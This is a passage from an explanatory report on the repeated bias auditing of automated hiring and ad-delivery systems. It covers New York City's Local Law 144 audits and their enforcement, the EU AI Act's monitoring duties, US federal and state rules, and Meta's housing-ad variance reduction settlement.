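The law sets no passing score, so what the audits have shown depends on what one counts. A double negative in the abstract of Gerchick and colleagues' paper makes it unclear whether most audits met the four-fifths rule, but the main text gives clear figures.

| What is counted | Share with no impact ratio below 0.80 |
|---|---|
| Single impact ratios, in the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected | 96% |
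| Sets of results by sex, by race, or by both (Gerchick and colleagues) | 77% |
| Whole audits (Gerchick and colleagues) | 47% |

Nearly all the ratios were above 0.80, but more than half of the audits had at least one below it. These findings can both be true because each audit contains many ratios. A full audit has 23: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.80, 61% of full audits would have at least one below it.

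None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other sets showed no clear pattern. Some low ratios must be due to chance, because many groups are tiny. In the city's first worked example, the only ratio below 0.80 is for the 17 Native American women, 7 of whom passed. One more pass would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

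An audit can also hide disparities by using the wrong comparison group. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose a tool passes 50% of Asian, 40% of white and 36% of Black applicants. The correct ratio for Black applicants is 0.72, but an auditor who compares them with white applicants gets 0.90.

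Some auditors give a verdict anyway. BABL AI, for example, "passed" tools against its own standards, including in audits of the vendor Eightfold that had no demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit with a failing verdict.

### How good are the data behind the audits?

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.80 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, a deliberately extreme assumption. The share dropped to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

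About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the source of the rest was unclear. One audit that used test data, for the recruitment company Landed, generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so this audit could not have revealed anything about how the tool treats people. Test data for an image-analysis tool from HackerRank, which sells coding tests, produced identical selection rates for every group. The tool may treat every group alike, but the identical rates could equally result from the design of the test.

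Pooling caused another problem, which Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates". JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the interview company HireVue, and these audits appear to include results from the same underlying analyses. The city's rules allow employers to share an audit, but someone who compared JetBlue's audit with Pfizer's might think the two employers had obtained similar results independently.

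The researchers also could not find the tool's date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits. They could not tell which jobs the tool was for in 62%, though the law doesn't require this information. Without it, a reader can't analyze the results by position, which is how the disparities at pymetrics were found.

### Can one year's audit be compared with the next?

Gerchick and colleagues made the first attempt to compare employers' audits from one year to the next. They had 25 reports from 2023 but found a 2024 successor for only 13. The other employers may have missed the deadline, stopped using the tool or posted the new audit somewhere hard to find. The researchers compared how the paired audits were done but did not establish whether any tool had become fairer.

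Nearly all the pairs of audits used the same auditor and the same type of data, which makes them easier to compare, but the periods they covered make comparison harder. Two audits of HackerRank's plagiarism detector seem to use data from the same period, so the second may not cover the year between them. The 2024 audit of the student recruitment platform RippleMatch used newer data, while the one for Paradox, another vendor, combined new data with old. The law allows all of this because it limits the age of the audit but not of the data.

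An audit that includes old data can hide a sudden change, just as an average since launch can. Suppose an employer submits its last three years of records, with equal numbers of men and women each year. Men's pass rate stays at 40%, but women's drops from 40% to 20% in the third year. The impact ratio for that year is 0.50, but the audit's three-year ratio is 0.83, which still meets the four-fifths rule.

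Even with separate data for each year, small changes in an impact ratio are weak evidence of a real change. Suppose an employer has 2,000 male and 2,000 female applicants a year, 30% of the men pass each year, and the women's impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The z-score for that change is 1.3, so chance could easily explain it. A reader can do this calculation from the published counts, but can't tell whether the vendor changed the software, because the law doesn't require a version number.

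Last year's audit may also no longer be online. The law requires only the most recent summary, and some employers and auditors posted it at the same web address as the old one. Gerchick and colleagues saved permanent copies, but had to drop one report that disappeared before they had archived it properly.

### How has the city enforced the law?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The review covered July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local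 Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two real complaints in two years.

The Department relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice. If an employer ignores the law and gives no notice, applicants may not know that they have anything to complain about.

The Department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers posted results. One company can have several violations, so these may have involved fewer than 17 companies. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that had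 posted no audit.

The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one partly, and promised to track complaints, monitor the yearly deadline and consult the city's technology office. But according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, conducts many of these audits, the Department declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It could therefore be missing widespread non-compliance.

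The city has taken a tougher line on business in 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the Department, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In the autumn, Commissioner Sam Levine outlined an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. It is less clear how much of this added capacity has gone into checking bias audits, since the Department has also focused on pricing and subscriptions. Separately, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

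### What can be said for the law?

Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms. Before the law, job seekers mostly depended on vendors such as pymetrics and HireVue to publish audits voluntarily. The law created the first public record of selection rates and impact ratios across many vendors. Researchers needed that record to find the duplicates, the wrong comparison groups and the random test scores.

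The main argument against this defence is that a poor audit may be worse than none if people trust it. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Job seekers or employers choosing software could easily take such a claim at face value.

Many of the gaps would be easy to close. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to a public register before they use a tool, keep old audits online, and state the software version and the dates of the data. With a register, the city could spot an overdue audit without waiting for a complaint. It would still miss employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt, so a future law could also require employers to register any hiring software they don't audit and explain why.

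Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell audits, call the law an important step towards standard practice. They want auditors to use only data from the last 12 months of hiring relevant to New York. This would make yearly figures easier to compare, but small employers would have fewer records and might use pooled or test data more often. It might be better to publish each year's figures separately and add a figure combining several years when the numbers are small.

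They also point out that auditors depend on data from the companies they audit. They suggest that regulators pick a small random sample of audited systems each year and run the software themselves, alongside the developers and auditors, to check that the submitted data are genuine. If the city checked 5% of audits this way each year, a company that always submitted false data would have about a 23% chance of being checked within five years. At those odds, a $500 penalty would be a weak deterrent, so the city would need to raise the fine for false data or check more audits.

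## What do other laws and settlements require to be checked again?

New York City is unusual in setting a yearly deadline for bias audits of hiring software. Most other laws either require companies to monitor their systems without specifying how often, or make them liable for discrimination and leave the testing up to them. The most detailed example of repeated testing under outside supervision comes from a settlement over housing advertisements on Facebook.

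| Regime | What must be repeated, and when | Who checks | Who sees the result | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, vendors | Monitoring for as long as the system is in use | Vendor | Regulators, on request | Not in practice before 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, deployers | Monitoring during use | Employer | Vendor and regulator, if there is a risk | From 2 December 2027 |
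| US Uniform Guidelines | Adverse impact for each job, at least yearly | Employer | Federal agencies, on request | Yes, but the EEOC plans to rescind its version |
| California employment rules | Nothing, but recent tests count in a dispute | Employer or vendor | State agency or court | Yes, since October 2025 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No bias test | Nobody | Nobody | From January 2027 |
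| Meta settlement | Gaps in who sees housing advertisements, every four months | Meta, then an outside reviewer | Justice Department and the public | No, the term ran to June 2026 |

### The European Union's monitoring duties

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The vendor must write a monitoring plan and keep it with the technical documentation, which regulators can inspect. The article sets no interval, fairness measure or threshold, and the vendor doesn't have to publish anything. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026, but a 2026 amendment instead requires it to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

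Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers that deploy a hiring system to monitor its operation according to the vendor's instructions. An employer with reason to think the system threatens applicants' fundamental rights must stop using it and tell the vendor and the national regulator. A breach of EU discrimination law can count as a "serious incident", which the vendor must report within 15 days of learning about it.

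The Act also requires a vendor to assess whether a hiring system meets its requirements before selling it, and to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the vendor did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the vendor described in advance don't count. A vendor that described its retraining in advance could therefore retrain a model on each year's hires without ever repeating the assessment, although retraining can change the impact ratio.

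None of these duties applies to the hiring systems now in use. The amendment postponed the main rules for hiring software to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 72, which has formally applied since August 2026, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and hiring software will not be classed as high-risk until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to avoid such changes. Vendors and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An agency like Barcelona Activa could therefore use an unchanged platform for almost four more years before the duties applied.

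Once the rules apply, a national equality body will be able to get a vendor's documentation through the market regulator, which must request it from the vendor or employer if necessary. The Commission's AI Office alone will supervise vendors whose systems are built into a very large online platform. These systems could include some of LinkedIn's hiring tools. The Office can order access to a system, appoint outside auditors, and impose penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate, of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Applicants and independent researchers get no comparable right to see the results.

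### Why do vendors need employers' data?

Article 72 gives the vendor the main duty to monitor, but employers hold most of the outcome data. A vendor may know only how its software scored people, not whom the employer interviewed and hired. In Barcelona, the records were split between the agency, the vendor and the employers.

The split can hide a disparity from everyone. Suppose 40 employers use the same software, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. Each invites 30 of the men and 24 of the women to an interview, an impact ratio of 0.80. Each employer would get a z of about 0.96, so chance could easily explain its gap. With the records of all 40, the vendor would get a z of about 6.0, which chance would almost never produce. But if the employers keep their interview records to themselves, the vendor can't do the calculation.

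The AI Act only partly solves this problem. Employers must inform vendors of what they observe only "where relevant", which is much weaker than a duty to send interview and hiring results every month. An employer that relies on the Act's permission to process ethnicity data also can't pass those records to anyone else.

Vendors and employers could settle most of this in their contracts. Each month, the employer could send the vendor a table of totals by group, job, stage and software version, without sharing individual records. Small employers would have to wait until their groups were large enough to report safely. The Commission's template would be a good place for a standard format, since vendors can't easily combine tables that define a shortlist differently.

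### Federal rules in the United States

The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 direct employers with more than 100 employees to determine, at least once a year, whether their selection process for each job has an adverse impact. The check covers every sex, racial and ethnic group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or the relevant workforce. It is better than New York's audit in one respect, because it examines each job separately. But employers don't have to publish the results or send them to anyone, and an agency normally sees them only if it investigates.

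In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The law firm Jackson Lewis says the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is shifting away from disparate impact cases. In June 2026, the Justice Department supported that shift by issuing an opinion that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. However, the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

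The opinion also proposes a lighter burden for employers. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer would need only to show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it helps serve a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the disparity and identify a fairer alternative that works equally well. If courts accepted this, a yearly ratio for the whole hiring process would be even weaker evidence, and figures for each stage from before and after a software update would be more useful.

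Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, rejects the opinion's central claim that the law pushes employers to favour some groups. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that Title VII forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer can keep any requirement the job really needs if no less discriminatory alternative exists. She gives the example of a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it couldn't show was related to the job, although many of them had already done such work successfully. The EEOC won relief for the women in 2021.

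The two sides disagree mainly about what employers do in practice. An employer that can cheaply prove its test is relevant has no reason to balance its results by race, but one that can't may be tempted to adjust them until they reach 0.80, which is the danger the Justice Department describes. Burrows's answer is therefore stronger for tests backed by good evidence than for new software that nobody has compared with job performance, although applicants most need someone to check that software.

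### California, Illinois and Colorado

California's employment rules don't require a bias audit, but they give employers a reason to repeat one. If an applicant claims that an automated system discriminated, the employer's testing, or lack of it, is relevant evidence. The rules mention how recent the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that tested its software once in 2025 would therefore have a weaker defence in 2028 than one that had tested every version. In July 2026, legislators were considering bills that would require testing, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

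A separate set of California regulations, on privacy, requires businesses covered by the state's privacy law to assess the risks of using automated systems for significant decisions such as hiring. They must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The assessment covers risks to people's privacy broadly, so a business could complete it without calculating an impact ratio.

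Illinois HB 3773 makes employers liable if their use of AI in hiring has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and requires them to notify people that they use it. It sets no schedule for testing. It also bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or other protected traits. It has no clear exception for audits, so an employer should get legal advice before estimating applicants' race with BISG, which uses their surnames and ZIP codes.

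Colorado came closest to imposing a general duty to check again. Its 2024 AI Act would have required employers to assess each high-risk system every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. But the state repealed the Act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026).

The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review. Some rejected applicants will be able to correct inaccurate data about themselves and ask a person to reconsider, but only the state attorney general can enforce the law, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according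 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Individual complaints might expose an error in one person's record, but are unlikely to reveal an impact ratio of 0.70 because no applicant can see how the others fared.

### How did Meta's settlement work?

In June 2022, the US government accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing advertisements. Advertisers choose a target audience, but Meta's software decides who in that audience sees each advertisement. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. Under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a "variance reduction system" that narrows gaps in ad delivery by sex and estimated race.

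The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and people who see more advertisements count for more. The actual audience is the people who saw the housing advertisement. Variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the two:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{groups}} \left|\,\text{share of eligible audience} - \text{share of impressions}\,\right|$$

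An impression is one display of the advertisement. If women make up 55% of the eligible audience but receive 47% of the impressions, the variance by sex is (0.08 + 0.08)/2, or 8%.

Once an advertisement is running, the system repeatedly measures its variance and changes Meta's bids on the advertiser's behalf. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the auction behind each display. Meta multiplies the bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adds a score for the advertisement's quality. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 5, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.03. Its total is 0.13, so it would lose to a rival with 0.15. If the system raises the bid by 30%, the total becomes 0.16 and the housing advertisement wins. The model that decides whether to raise or lower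 a bid uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, and doesn't receive the user's sex or race directly.

### What did the reviewer find?

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for "coverage", the share of housing advertisements with a variance at or below a given limit. The targets rose during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table shows the targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, beside the May to August 2024 results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

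| Limit on variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for a wider set that included advertisements with as few as 300 impressions.

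Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta reported its coverage, and Guidehouse recalculated the figures from Meta's totals for each advertisement. The two sets of figures matched exactly for summer 2024, which mainly shows that Meta calculated its figures correctly from those totals.

Besides checking the arithmetic, Guidehouse compared its own sampling and race estimates with Meta's, using 10 million invented users and 10,000 invented advertisements. It also recalculated the real results as if every advertisement with doubtful data had failed. This lowered coverage for race at the 10% limit in the wider set from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. But Guidehouse had no individual records from the period and, as Imana and colleagues note, ran no test advertisements, so it had little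 way to tell whether Meta's totals were correct.

If Meta missed a target, it had to explain why and describe a remedy. The parties could start the formal dispute process only after two missed periods in a row, and that process allowed at least 60 days for talks before the matter went to court. Guidehouse's report covering May to August came out on 30 October. On that timetable, about a year could pass after a failure began before a court could issue an order.

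### Did the targets measure the right thing?

The variance measure is less demanding than it looks. In the example with 8% variance, women saw the advertisement at 0.73 times the men's rate, relative to their shares of the eligible audience. That would fail the four-fifths rule but meets the 10% limit. The measure protects small groups even less. If Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience, none of them see the advertisement, and the other groups take up their share, the variance is 10%, which still meets the 10% limit. The advertisement misses the 5% limit, but the final target allows 39% of the larger advertisements to miss it.

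Imana and colleagues identify other weaknesses in the terms. The measure counts impressions instead of people, so an advertisement appears balanced if 500 men each see it once and 100 women each see it five times. Meta could also reduce the variance by showing an advertisement to fewer men without showing it to more women.

Small and large advertisements also count equally towards the targets. Suppose 92 advertisements with 2,000 impressions each meet the 10% limit for sex, and eight with a million each do not. Coverage is 92%, just above the target, although the eight failures account for 98% of all impressions. The terms allowed this outcome, but the example is not evidence that Meta did it.

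To measure the system's effects, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of otherwise identical campaigns, one with the system and one without it. The system reduced variance, but the advertisements reached fewer people for the same money. An alternative that split the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group at a lower cost. A reviewer could run the same kind of test each period, since it requires only an ordinary advertiser's account.

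The repeated checks of outcomes in Meta's 2022 settlement were still an improvement on its 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance. In 2019, Meta agreed to restrict how advertisers targeted housing advertisements and to modify a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's customers. A later outside audit, cited by Imana and colleagues, found that the modified tool still produced demographically biased audiences. The 2022 settlement required Meta to stop using the tool for housing advertisements.

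### What happened with job advertisements?

Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States, and Imana and colleagues confirm that it did. The extension could affect who hears about a vacancy, which most hiring audits don't examine. But it was voluntary, and the agreed targets and Guidehouse's reviews covered only housing, so nobody outside Meta had to check whether the system worked as well for jobs.

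The court's oversight ran until 27 June 2026, and the agreement did not require Meta to keep the system after that. The Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports. The last one covers advertisements up to August 2024, so the listed reports cover less than half of the four-year term.

### Fixed dates, changes or continuous monitoring?

A fixed date is easy to enforce because a regulator can see that a report is late. It also produces a regular series of figures. The drawback is that a fault can go unexamined for months. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time of year, the average delay before the next check is six months with yearly checks and two months with checks every four months, not counting the time the analysis takes.

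A check after each change can be much faster, but only if the rule covers that change. Barcelona's gap narrowed with no documented retraining, and Jobindex's recommendations became more balanced although the model was never retrained. A rule that applied only to software updates would have missed both shifts. It could also miss the combined effect of small updates. If each of ten updates cuts women's pass rate by 2% and leaves men's unchanged, an impact ratio of 1.00 falls to 0.82, though no single update looks important. Vendors should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the original.

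Continuous monitoring can detect a shift whatever its cause, if the employer has enough applicants. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is doing it. Pymetrics said it retested its models after release, but the 2020 audit didn't cover those retests. Article 72 of the AI Act has the same weakness, because a vendor that has a plausible monitoring plan and reports no problems may have a fair system or may not be monitoring it.

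Colorado's repealed Act required an assessment every year and another after each substantial modification. A stronger rule would add monthly monitoring by the employer and vendor, and require the yearly report to include the monthly counts and the date of every update. A regulator could then see whether the monitoring should have raised an alarm and how long the company took to respond.
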